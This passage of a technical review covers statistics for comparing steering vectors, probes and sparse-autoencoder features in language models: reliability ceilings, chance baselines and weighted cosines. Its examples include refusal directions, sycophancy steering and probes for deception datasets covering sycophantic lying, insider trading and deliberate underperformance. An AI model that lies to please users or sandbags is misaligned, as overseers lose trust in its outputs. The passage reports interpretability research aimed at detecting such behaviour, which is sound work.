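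A direction can have high agreement and still track sentence length, so Said and colleagues rejected any layer where the sentiment direction had a cosine of .15 or more with a direction for sentence length. This had happened with the Yoruba direction in AfroLlama computed by averaging activations over all tokens, which had an agreement of .943 but tracked sentence length. Under the length rule, no layer qualified for that combination of model, language and averaging method. When they relaxed the limit to .20, one layer qualified, with an agreement of .385.

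The study also compared directions from different kinds of text. In Hausa and Yoruba, the median cosine with native writing was .338 for human translations of the English messages, .398 for machine translations, and .756 for native messages translated into English and back. Low cosines like the first two can occur because the directions differ or because the measurements are noisy. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, native and machine-translated Hausa had a cosine of .375, little more than half the ceiling of .704 set by noise, so the two texts probably do give different directions. In the smallest Gemma model, native and human-translated Yoruba had a cosine of .058 against a ceiling of .082, and neither direction is repeatable enough to tell whether they differ.

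### One behaviour, several cues and datasets

Nguyen and colleagues steered models to mention a planted hint in their reasoning. They compared mean-difference vectors for four kinds of hint: an appeal to a Stanford professor, a block of XML metadata, a clue to how a grader would score the answer, and an unethical insider tip. In Gemma-3 12B, the professor, metadata and insider-tip vectors had cosines of .49 to .82 with one another, but the grader vector had cosines of −.13 to −.20 with those three. Across question sets, the GPQA and MMLU vectors had a cosine of .78, but the BBH vector had cosines of only .15 and .04 with them.

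The low values are hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues chose each vector's layer separately. In Gemma-3 12B, the BBH vector came from layer 3 and the GPQA vector from layer 15. The team treats the vectors as comparable because all layers share one coordinate system, but a concept's direction can change between layers. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that in image networks, adding a concept's vector from one layer does not have the same effect as adding its vector from another. When Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the vectors for all four hints from templated replies at a single middle layer, the average cosine was .88 in both Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 4B, although the original 4B vectors had shown no consistent agreement. The templates may account for some of this similarity, since replies written to one pattern have more in common than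 the attitude they express toward hints.

Noise could explain other low values. Nguyen and colleagues compared the cosines with those of random directions, but did not report how repeatable each vector was. The vector for the professor hint in Gemma-3 12B came from 171 replies that mentioned the hint and 112 that did not. For the metadata hint in Qwen-3.5 9B, the numbers were 41 and 242. The smaller group contributes most of the error in a difference of means, so the second vector has about twice the noise variance of the first if the activations vary equally. A low cosine with such a vector might reflect a different hint, a different layer or too few replies.

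Independent noise moves a cosine towards 0, though, so it can't explain the cosine of −.84 between the grader and insider-tip vectors in Gemma-3 4B. Something separates the two groups of replies strongly in both cases, but in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues note the figure without interpreting it.

### When the correction fails

The reliability ceiling is an expected value, not a hard limit. It depends on the errors in the two directions being independent, and the observed cosine can exceed it when they are not. In Said and colleagues' study, the cosine exceeded the ceiling in all 15 comparisons between native and back-translated text. For Yoruba in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, with activations averaged over tokens, the cosine was .729 and the ceiling .429. The back-translated messages came from the native ones, so both sets shared whatever was unrepresentative about the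 native messages. Varshney used the same 89 prompts per group before and after quantizing a model to 8 bits, and the two refusal directions had a cosine of .9999, although the split-half agreement was only .983. Researchers who extract directions from the same prompts in two versions of a model should expect cosines above the ceiling, which do not prove that fresh prompts would give the same direction.

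Dividing by the ceiling can also go wrong when the errors are independent. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, studied the equivalent correction for correlations, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. They correlated two scores of how hard each image is for a network to learn, separately within each of the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image collection. Each class had about 500 images, and each score was an average over two training runs. The corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000.

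The cause is a denominator close to zero, since some of the estimated reliabilities were tiny and a few were negative. Li and Ni prove that the correction has an infinite mean squared error whenever a reliability estimate can fall arbitrarily close to zero with enough probability. This is because the squared result is at least the squared correlation divided by that estimate, and the average of 1/t over an interval that starts at zero is infinite. Computing the correlation and the reliabilities from separate training runs does not help, because the denominator can still be near zero. The problem shrinks as reliability and the number of measured items increase. Forcing impossible values back to 1 or −1 keeps the error finite, but in a simulation with 50 items and a reliability of .2, the mean squared error was still .52, compared with .12 for no correction.

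Li and Ni propose a gated correction, which first tests whether each reliability is significantly above zero. If either fails, the correlation is left uncorrected and flagged. If both pass, the method divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which tends to correct too little. In the simulation with 50 items, the gate left the correlation uncorrected in 87% of runs. With 500 items, it usually allowed the correction, and the error fell from .105 to .048.

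Their results concern correlations between scores for many separate items, and only some of them apply to cosines between directions. Errors must still be independent, and a small denominator is still a danger. For example, one of Said and colleagues' Yoruba directions had a split-half agreement of −.053, which leaves its ceiling undefined. The significance test and the confidence intervals do not apply, because they treat the items as independent. A direction's coordinates are not independent, so 4,096 coordinates cannot be treated as 4,096 items. The proof does not cover split-half cosines either, although the arithmetic behind it is the same.

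A gate for directions would have to resample whatever the researcher drew independently, such as topics, speakers or prompts. Said and colleagues' intervals, computed by leaving out one topic at a time, could serve this purpose. For Yoruba in the smallest Gemma model, the interval for split-half agreement runs from −.100 to .302, so a researcher should not correct any cosine that involves this direction. In the next larger model, the interval runs from .207 to .591, which passes, but it is still wide after the Spearman–Brown step, from .34 to .74. Suppose that two directions are both this uncertain and have an observed cosine of .40. That cosine is 70% of the ceiling if the researcher uses the best estimates of repeatability, and 54% if they use the upper ends of the intervals, which is more cautious.

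Kuli's design uses equally large samples for every comparison and reports the cosine between two directions next to each direction's agreement with itself. Readers can then see that .60 is close to .65 without using the division to estimate what the cosine would be with unlimited data.

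## Choosing the chance baseline

Directions that have nothing to do with each other can still have a cosine well above zero. A researcher who finds a cosine of .4 therefore needs to know how often unrelated directions would reach it, and that depends on what counts as unrelated. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, took a mean-difference direction that steers the model Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy and compared it with 320 baseline directions of each of three kinds:

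| Baseline directions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Middle 90% of cosines | Share at .5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .014 | −.022 to .024 | 0% |
| Random, inside the top eight principal components | .338 | −.554 to .574 | 7.8% |
| Rebuilt after random label flips | .577 | −.873 to .875 | 25.3% |

A cosine of .4 is 28 standard deviations above zero by the first baseline, 1.2 by the second and .7 by the third. The baselines differ in how much of a real extraction they keep. A baseline that keeps more is harder to exceed, and exceeding it supports a more specific claim.

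### Random directions

The simplest baseline draws d independent numbers from a normal distribution and divides them by the length of the resulting vector, which makes every direction equally likely. To see how the cosines behave, rotate the space until the direction under study lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of all d coordinates sum to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the standard deviation of the cosine is exactly 1/√d. At width 4,096 that is .016. The exact density is

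p(c) = Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d − 1)/2)) · (1 − c²)^((d − 3)/2),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With thousands of dimensions the curve is almost indistinguishable from a normal one. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, use the average absolute cosine as their reference instead. It is √(2/(πd)), or .035 at width 512.

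This baseline uses only the model's width, so beating it shows only that two directions have something in common. At Qwen3-14B's width of 5,120, a cosine of .04 is 2.9 standard deviations above zero, and chance would produce a value that far from zero about once in 240 tries. But the two directions are still 87.7 degrees apart, and the component they share is .16% of the squared length, which is negligible for almost any purpose. Davenport's objection to significance tests on congruence coefficients applies more strongly here, because the large width makes tiny cosines significant.

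Researchers who compare subspaces use random subspaces as a chance baseline. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, compared the subspace from which a probe reads the correct answer with the one from which a probe reads the model's choice. The mean angle between them was 60 to 80 degrees in middle layers, compared with 88.7 degrees for random subspaces.

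### Random directions with the activations' covariance

Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. A better baseline draws from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ as the activations. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances along the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions that account for the most variance, in order. For two independent draws u and v, (u · v)² averages Σλᵢ², and the squared length of each averages Σλᵢ. The standard deviation of their cosine is therefore about

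√(Σλᵢ²) / Σλᵢ = 1/√k, where k = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

k is the effective dimension. It equals d if the variance is the same in every direction, and it falls as the variance becomes concentrated in fewer directions. If a model of width 4,096 has variance 100 along ten directions and variance 1 along the rest, k is about 250 and the standard deviation is .063, four times the value for directions drawn without regard to covariance.

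Such draws correspond to the difference in average activations when texts are split at random into two groups. This difference is pure sampling error, and its covariance is proportional to Σ. Beating this baseline shows that the labels in the two datasets capture something in common beyond the usual variation in activations.

For a given unit direction v, cosines between v and the differences between random groups have a standard deviation of √(vᵀΣv / tr Σ), the square root of the share of activation variance along v. If a refusal direction accounts for 4% of the variance, the standard deviation is 0.2. This can be well above 1/√k, so it is worth computing for the direction under study.

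Other steps in an analysis can raise the chance baseline. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how three narrow harmful fine-tunes shifted the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After Nadaf removed a component common to all three, the shifts agreed at .90. The chance level for random directions at this width is .014, but random weight changes of matching size, put through the same analysis, gave .11. Nadaf attributes the difference to the removal step, which leaves correlated remainders. That cannot be the whole reason, because the random changes agreed even more, at .16, before the removal. The .90 agreement is far above both baselines, but an agreement of .10 would have been well above .014 and still below the .11 that random weight changes produced.

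### Directions inside the leading principal components

Luo and colleagues' second family consists of directions drawn uniformly at random from the subspace spanned by the top eight principal components of the activations. This subspace contains most of the variation, but the draw uses no information about the labels.

If a direction lies entirely inside the subspace spanned by m components, its cosine with random directions from that subspace has a standard deviation of 1/√m, which is .354 for eight components. If only part of the direction lies inside, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the length of that part. The measured .338 implies that roughly nine tenths of the sycophancy direction's squared length lies in eight of 5,120 dimensions. Random directions drawn from the full space are an easy baseline to beat because they are spread over all 5,120 dimensions, whereas this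 direction and probably many others from the same model are concentrated in a small subspace.

A cosine above about .57 would exceed 95% of this family and show that the agreement goes beyond a shared tendency to lie along the dominant components. This threshold depends on how many components the researcher keeps. With 100, the standard deviation could not exceed .1. Anyone who uses this baseline should choose the number of components in advance or report results for several choices.

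### Directions rebuilt after flipping labels

The third family reuses the real examples. Luo and colleagues' direction is the average of n = 128 differences dᵢ, each between the activations on the two members of a pair. To make a baseline direction, they give every difference a random sign and average again:

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Randomly flipping the signs of the differences keeps the texts, the pairing, the estimation method and the sizes of the differences. It removes the link between the differences and their labels, so the flipped averages are zero on average, but a single flipped average is often close to the real direction or its opposite. In the cosines that Luo and colleagues measured, the standard deviation and the share above .5 almost exactly match those of a number picked uniformly between −1 and 1, which are .577 and a quarter.

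#### The diagnostic A

They explain the spread with a short calculation. Write u for the unit vector along the real direction and pᵢ = dᵢ · u for the part of each difference that lies along it. The component of a flipped average along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ, which has standard deviation rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. The length of the flipped average is about rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other gives

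sd(cos) ≈ A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(‖dᵢ‖).

The √n cancels, so collecting more pairs does not shrink the spread. A larger sample makes the flipped average shorter, but the cosine does not depend on length. If every pair has the same difference, for example, each flipped average is a positive or negative multiple of that difference, and the cosine is 1 or −1 unless the flips cancel exactly.

A² is the share of the differences' squared length that lies along the real direction. The covariance baseline has a formula of the same form, but it uses variance around the average, whereas A² also includes the average itself. A strong, consistent concept therefore raises A and brings the baseline closer to the direction being tested.

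For the sycophancy direction A is .606, close to the measured .577. Luo and colleagues also simulated 4,000 flipped directions at seven layers for each of three sets of pairs:

| Behaviour and model | A | Standard deviation of the cosine | Share at .5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | .424–.977 | .440–.921 | 15–48% |
| Complying with benign requests, Qwen3-14B | .777–.972 | .640–.870 | 32–46% |
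| Resisting sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | .436–.983 | .454–.917 | 15–47% |

Across the 21 combinations, A had a correlation of .979 with the simulated spread and an average error of .075. The approximation gets worse when some differences are much longer than others. All three sets come from related Qwen models.

The same thing should happen when examples are not paired and a researcher shuffles the labels. Pooling harmful and harmless prompts adds ‖μ‖²/4 to the variance along the mean difference μ, so directions computed from shuffled labels also vary more along μ. The split-half agreements of Varshney's refusal directions imply that the cosines between these shuffled-label directions and the real one would have a standard deviation of at least .39 at the noisiest layer and .63 at the cleanest.

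#### What the flip test can establish

Luo and colleagues compared the real direction's effect on the model's answers with the effects of 320 flipped directions. Four flipped directions had a larger effect, and all four had cosines above .80 with the real direction. After correction for testing three families, the p-value was .0156, above the threshold of .01 they had set in advance. An earlier run with 100 draws per family could not have reached that threshold, because the smallest possible corrected value was 3/101, or about .03.

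Luo and colleagues keep the test and its result despite the overlap. The test's validity depends on exchangeability, meaning that if the labels meant nothing, each pair would have been equally likely to come out either way round. A baseline can satisfy this condition and still overlap heavily with the real direction. However, the overlap limits which alternatives the test can tell apart, because the real direction is being compared with versions of itself. Luo and colleagues therefore make a narrower claim about specificity and recommend that researchers publish A and the full distribution of cosines alongside the p-value.

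They could not fully check exchangeability in their own data. The preferred reply in each pair always began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so a direction that only separated the two words could also beat the flipped-label baseline. Beating this baseline shows that the labels mark a consistent difference, but not necessarily the intended one.

Because of this overlap, failing to beat a flipped-pair baseline is weak evidence that two extracted directions differ. The natural test is to flip the pairs behind one direction and take cosines with the other, and the same derivation applies with the other direction as u. If both are good estimates of the sycophancy direction, about 5% of the flipped directions will have a cosine of at least .875 with the other direction, so a true match with a cosine of .85 would fail a test at the 5% level.

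### Directions for other behaviours

A researcher who claims that two malice directions match usually means that they share something specific to malice, beyond what all persona vectors share. The most relevant baseline is therefore a set of directions for other behaviours, extracted with the same templates, judge, layer and sample size. This baseline includes the effects of the extraction procedure, such as any length or theatricality that comes with acting out a trait. If the two malice directions are much more similar to each other than to the baseline directions, the similarity is specific to the behaviour.

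This baseline can be demanding because directions for different traits can have cosines far from zero. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for calm and dependable had a cosine of .751, those for outgoing and careless .635, and those for calm and careless −.714. The paper attributes these values to stereotypes in the training text, such as the association of calm people with reliability, and not to flaws in the vectors. The cosines alone don't show whether stereotypes or a shared artefact of the extraction produced them. Either way, a cosine of .75 between two trait directions does not show that they represent the same trait.

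*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) likewise found that directions for the Big Five traits were correlated. Making them all perpendicular considerably weakened steering, so the researchers removed the overlap only between pairs with a cosine above .5. This suggests that the shared components contribute to steering. Trait directions are not a neutral baseline for refusal either. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, conscientiousness pointed away from the refusal direction more than any other Big Five trait, and only neuroticism pointed towards it.

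Nadaf designed such a baseline deliberately. The model read identical replies after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the same speaker as cautious. The differences gave a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of four topics, such as code and sport. Nadaf built subspaces for style and for topic from equally varied sets of contrasts, and measured overlap as an average squared cosine:

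| Comparison | Overlap | Equivalent cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspaces from different domains | .513 | .72 |
| Shared persona subspace and shared style subspace | .182 | .43 |
| Shared persona subspace and shared topic subspace | .097 | .31 |
| Random subspaces of the same size as the shared ones | .0016 | .04 |

Persona subspaces overlap with each other 657 times as much as random four-dimensional subspaces would, but only 2.8 times as much as they overlap with style subspaces. The smaller ratio is more informative because persona and style subspaces also overlap far more than chance.

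Style subspaces from different domains agreed even better with one another, at .801. Nadaf points out that this is the wrong comparison for persona, since a formal register looks much the same in medicine and in code. The baseline for persona is its overlap with style.

Comparing against closely related behaviours, such as calm and dependable, sets a very high baseline. With a mixture of opposites, large positive and negative cosines can cancel, leaving an average near zero. Using only a few behaviours also makes the p-value coarse. With ten, the smallest p-value that ranking can produce is 1/11. It is best to choose the behaviours before looking at the cosines and to report every one.

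### When the match is the best of many

So far each baseline has assumed one comparison. If a researcher compares directions at every layer and reports the best agreement, or searches a large collection for the closest match, the baseline has to include the search. The largest of N cosines with random directions is roughly

√(2 ln N / d).

For 16,000 candidates at width 4,096, the formula gives .069, which is more than four standard deviations above zero and slightly higher than the true average of about .06. The chance baseline is much higher when the candidates occupy fewer dimensions. If they are spread evenly over 250 dimensions, the best of 16,000 typically reaches about .24 by chance, rising to about .5 over 50 dimensions and .7 over two dozen.

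Choosing the best of 40 layers also raises the cosine expected by chance. The best of 40 random cosines at width 4,096 is about .03, which is too small to matter much. With Luo and colleagues' eight-component baseline, the best of 40 independent tries would be around .64. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but no simple formula gives it. Researchers can correct for this by repeating the whole search for each baseline draw and keeping the largest cosine, or by choosing the layer on separate data, as Said and colleagues did.

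#### The .7 convention for sparse autoencoders

Searches of this kind are routine with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Two SAEs trained from different seeds list their features in different orders, so comparing them requires matching each feature in one to a feature in the other.

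Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on one layer of Pythia 160M. The cosines formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of features without a real counterpart. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder vector, which detects the feature, and its decoder vector, which writes it back, both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this rule 42% of features were shared, and only 30% in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Using each feature's nearest neighbour instead of a one-to-one pairing made almost no difference.

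The .7 threshold has since spread by citation. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, took it from Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, took it from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) took it from Gerasimov et al. But *Canonical Units* used .7 only for GPT-2 and .4 for SAEs on Google's Gemma models, basing both on exploratory analysis. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports the shares above three thresholds, .7, .8 and .9.

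Random directions fall far below .7 in these searches. Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries have 16,384 features at GPT-2's width of 768, so the best random match would be about .14. SAE features also cover much of the space. By one measure, the features that reappeared in nearly every run had an effective dimension of about 80% of the width, compared with about 60% for those that almost never reappeared.

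More realistic baselines also support the cut-off. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, and the share of features that reappeared across seeds fell sharply over a wide range of cut-offs. Automatic descriptions of these features could still score well, so a readable feature may not be reproducible. Peng and colleagues used principal components to check whether similar training data could explain the matches. Between 26% and 59% of SAE features had matches in SAEs trained on different data, compared with at most 15% of principal components (median 1%).

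Two features can match above .7 and still affect a model's output differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a vision model, separately removed its partner from another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. Among pairs with both cosines above .7, the changes were nearly the same for 304 of 512, 1,057 of 1,338 and 1,790 of 2,016 pairs in three settings. None of the 3,814 weaker pairs met this standard. Among the controls, it was met by none of the 9,600 pairs in which the second SAE had random directions, none of the 4,608 pairs with shuffled partners, and one of the 5,120 pairs with SAEs trained on random data of matching covariance. In these settings, cosines above .7 were nearly necessary for two features to have the same effect, but up to 41% of the pairs above that threshold did not.

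The share of features above .7 also depends on the training method. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights, and the share rose from under 10% to about 50% of the features still in use. The penalty had eliminated most of the other features, so part of the gain may come from the smaller dictionary.

None of this makes .7 a suitable cut-off for persona vectors or refusal directions. Paulo and Belrose chose it because thousands of matched features fell into two groups with a gap between them, and a single pair of mean-difference directions has no such gap. Under the .7 rule, the calm and dependable directions in *PERSONA* would count as the same direction.

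## Choosing the measure of similarity

The thresholds and chance baselines so far use the plain cosine, which gives every coordinate of activation space the same weight. Equal weighting suits some comparisons better than others. Weighting the coordinates by how much activations vary along them can change the cosine between two probes from strongly negative to strongly positive.

### What the plain cosine assumes

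Stretching one coordinate changes the plain cosine, but rotating the whole space does not. Using the plain cosine therefore assumes that the coordinates are scaled meaningfully, so that a unit along one counts as much as a unit along any other.

Suppose a model's activations have two independent coordinates, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 1. Two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −.80, so they look almost opposite. Yet their scores mostly agree, because both give the same weight to the first coordinate, which varies far more than the second. The activation (10, 1) scores 13 and 7 on the two probes, and (−10, 1) scores −7 and −13.

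The covariance-weighted cosine, or Mahalanobis cosine, takes this variation into account:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For the two probes it is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = +.83. The numerator is the covariance between the probes' scores, and the two factors under the root are the variances of those scores, so the measure is simply the correlation between the scores. A researcher can compute it without writing down Σ, by running both probes on the same texts.

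The result depends on the texts used to compute Σ. If the first coordinate had a variance of 9 instead of 100, the weighted cosine would be 0. A weighted cosine is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher names the dataset.

### Opposite weights for probes and mean differences

Suppose someone rewrites every activation h as Ah, where A is any invertible matrix. A mean difference d becomes Ad, and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ. A probe w has to become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w) to keep its scores. Substituting these gives

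(A⁻ᵀw₁)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)(A⁻ᵀw₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂

(Ad₁)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Ad₂) = d₁ᵀΣ⁻¹d₂.

A comparison that stays the same when the coordinates change therefore needs Σ for probes and Σ⁻¹ for mean differences. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) draws the same distinction between probe weights and data points. A large probe weight hardly matters on a coordinate where activations barely vary, but a shift of one unit along that coordinate is a large change.

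In the two-dimensional model, the mean differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a plain cosine of +.80. Weighting by Σ⁻¹ changes the cosine to −.83, because three units along the first coordinate are .3 standard deviations and one unit along the second is 1 standard deviation. Weighting by Σ, which is correct for probes, would give almost 1.

The two measures are closely related. Multiplying a mean difference d by the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ gives a Fisher probe, w = Σ⁻¹d, so w₁ᵀΣw₂ equals d₁ᵀΣ⁻¹d₂. Weighting two mean differences by Σ⁻¹ therefore measures whether they would make similar detectors. It does not necessarily measure whether they would steer the model similarly, because that depends on how later layers respond to a shift, which the activations' variance may not predict well.

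Plain cosine is a reasonable default for comparing two steering directions from the same layer of the same network, but not for comparing vectors everywhere in the model. Yao and colleagues point out that in standard attention, multiplying a head's query weights by any invertible matrix and its key weights by the inverse transpose does not change the model's output. The cosine between two key vectors therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This transformation does not change the residual stream, so it does not affect cosines between persona vectors or refusal directions there.

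### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed an earlier answer in 2024, starting from the model's output. A language model has a vector γ(y), called the unembedding, for every token y in its vocabulary. It gives y a probability proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), where λ is the final activation. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reparameterisation that transforms the unembeddings by an invertible matrix A and the activations by A⁻ᵀ, which leaves every probability the same. This can change the angles between vectors, so the output cannot determine which angles are right.

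Park, Choe and Veitch used meaning to decide. Two concepts are causally separable if either can change while the other stays fixed, as a word's language and its gender can. A causal inner product is a way of measuring angles that makes the directions for such concepts perpendicular. Their main example weights unembeddings by the inverse of their covariance across the vocabulary:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

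This formula is for differences between unembeddings. Directions in the final activations transform the other way, so the matching weight for them is Cov(γ). Adding u to the final activation changes the logit of token y by u · γ(y). The weighted cosine between two steering vectors is then the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the logit changes they cause. That is an attractive measure of similarity, but the argument covers only the last layer, and researchers often extract persona vectors and refusal directions from earlier layers.

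Later work has weakened the case for the causal inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the perpendicular directions Park's group found for categories and hierarchies of concepts are trivial in high-dimensional spaces. The LessWrong version of the post shows that random, untrained unembeddings have the same geometry after whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. A causal inner product near zero is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are separable, although *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still treats it as a sign of approximate separability.

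Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether whitening by the unembedding covariance helps carry concept directions from one language to another. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening did better than a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons. A control that stretched by the same amounts along randomly chosen axes did better than the rotation in 51.0%. These results give no reason to prefer weighting by the unembedding covariance, though they don't test whether separable concepts are perpendicular.

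The choice of weights can still matter a lot. Acharya and colleagues found that in all 17 models they studied, mean-difference directions for word-level concepts lay mostly where the unembeddings vary little. In 13 of the models, this tendency was stronger than for random directions. Weighting by the inverse covariance magnifies the components in these low-variance directions, while weighting by the covariance suppresses them.

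In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), the proposers now argue that the natural choice is instead information geometry, which measures a shift by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. For small shifts, this again uses the covariance of the unembeddings, but weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. Those probabilities change with the context, so the cosine between two steering vectors would too.

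### Predicting how truthfulness probes transfer

The strongest evidence for weighting by the activations' covariance comes from probes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ten datasets at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested each probe on the other datasets. Five datasets contain true and false statements of different kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Two contain new kinds of lying. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, a prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects. The last three are existing deception tests, which cover insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance.

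Probes for the five kinds of statement transferred well to one another, but had an AUROC of only about .55 on the two new kinds of lying. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random example from one class higher than a random example from the other, so chance is .5.

In a linear fit, the weighted cosine, with Σ taken from the test dataset, accounted for 98% of the variation in these AUROCs (R² = .98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Most plain cosines were near zero, even for pairs that transferred very well, such as definitional to empirical statements (AUROC = .99). The activations had an effective dimension below 100 in a space of 8,192, so two probes could differ in thousands of dimensions with little effect on their scores.

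Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte's paper is a follow-up that extends the result to 24 datasets, three models and several layers. R² for the weighted cosine was above .93 in every condition, while for the plain cosine it ranged from .06 to .72. They also derived the relationship. Let s be the distance between the two groups in the test data along the transferred probe, in standard deviations. If the groups are equally large and their scores follow normal curves, then

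AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation for the cosine holds when the best possible probe separates the test groups very well.

| Separation s | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .50 |
| 1 | .45 | .76 |
| 2 | .71 | .92 |
| 3 | .83 | .98 |
| 6 | .95 | above .999 |

Both quantities level off as s grows, so a plot of one against the other is nearly a straight line. The cut-offs used in psychology mean little on this scale, since moving from the .85 cut-off to the .95 cut-off raises the AUROC only from about .99 to almost 1.

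The derivation also makes the R² of .98 less surprising, because the cosine and the AUROC are both functions of the same separation. Computing the cosine requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the test domain, and anyone who has those examples can test the transfer directly. The result still confirms that the weighted cosine measures agreement between detectors, which the plain cosine often misses.

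The relationship is weaker for mean differences. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used a mean difference as the reference direction for the test domain, R² fell from .98 to .79. R² fell to .83 when they replaced the total covariance, which includes the gap between the groups, with the covariance within the groups. Researchers who compare persona vectors or refusal directions therefore cannot assume an R² of .98.

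Good transfer also doesn't show that two probes detect a single concept. Both might pick up the same accidental feature of the texts, or a mixture of several truth-related directions. Ying and colleagues found directions that worked across all the domains they trained on, removed them, and still found others that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. Failed transfer is also inconclusive, because a probe trained on all domains together did well on every one, including the kinds of lying that the other probes had missed.

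In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering with the general direction slightly reduced it. The general direction may combine several narrower ones without the model itself using it, which is a further reason for caution.

### Two directions for one concept

A probe and a mean difference can have a low cosine even when they come from the same examples. Sadeghi and Becker studied the directions produced by adding a constant λ to the diagonal of the probe's covariance matrix. As λ grows, the direction moves from the probe to the mean difference. They express λ in units of τ, the average within-group variance per dimension.

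They tested 13 values of λ and the mean difference itself, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A stronger push in any direction changes behaviour more, so they compared steering effects at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text. Detection was best near λ = τ, with AUROCs of .96 to .98, and fell to between .60 and .89 at the mean difference. Steering was best between 10τ and 316τ. A sweep over ten layers gave the same ordering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

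How much this matters for steering depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and intermediate directions steered 27–56% better. That advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

At the probe end of the family, the plain cosine with the mean difference was only .25 to .46. So a cosine of .35 between one team's truthfulness probe and another team's mean difference is not evidence that they found different concepts. The simplest remedy is to extract both directions by the same method. If only the probe's weights are available, multiplying them by the covariance of suitable activations converts them into a displacement. In the toy model from the first section, multiplying the probe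 (.5, 1, 0) by the variances 4, 1 and 1 gives exactly the mean difference, (2, 1, 0). For a regularised probe, the conversion is only approximate.

Sadeghi and Becker's results also support using the plain cosine for steering. They predicted each direction's effect by assuming that only its component along the mean difference changes behaviour, then adjusting for how strongly they could steer along that direction with the side effect held fixed. The predictions matched the shape of the steering curves in all six combinations of model and concept, with correlations of .91 to 1.00, but were less accurate about the size of the effects. In Gemma, the truthfulness direction at λ = τ had 64% of the mean difference's effect, about twice the predicted 33%, so a low cosine with a working steering direction does not rule out a substantial effect.

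### Centring

Centring subtracts the average activation from every activation. It does not change a mean difference, because both means shift by the same amount. It also leaves a probe's weights unchanged if the probe adds a constant to its score, because the constant adjusts to offset the shift.

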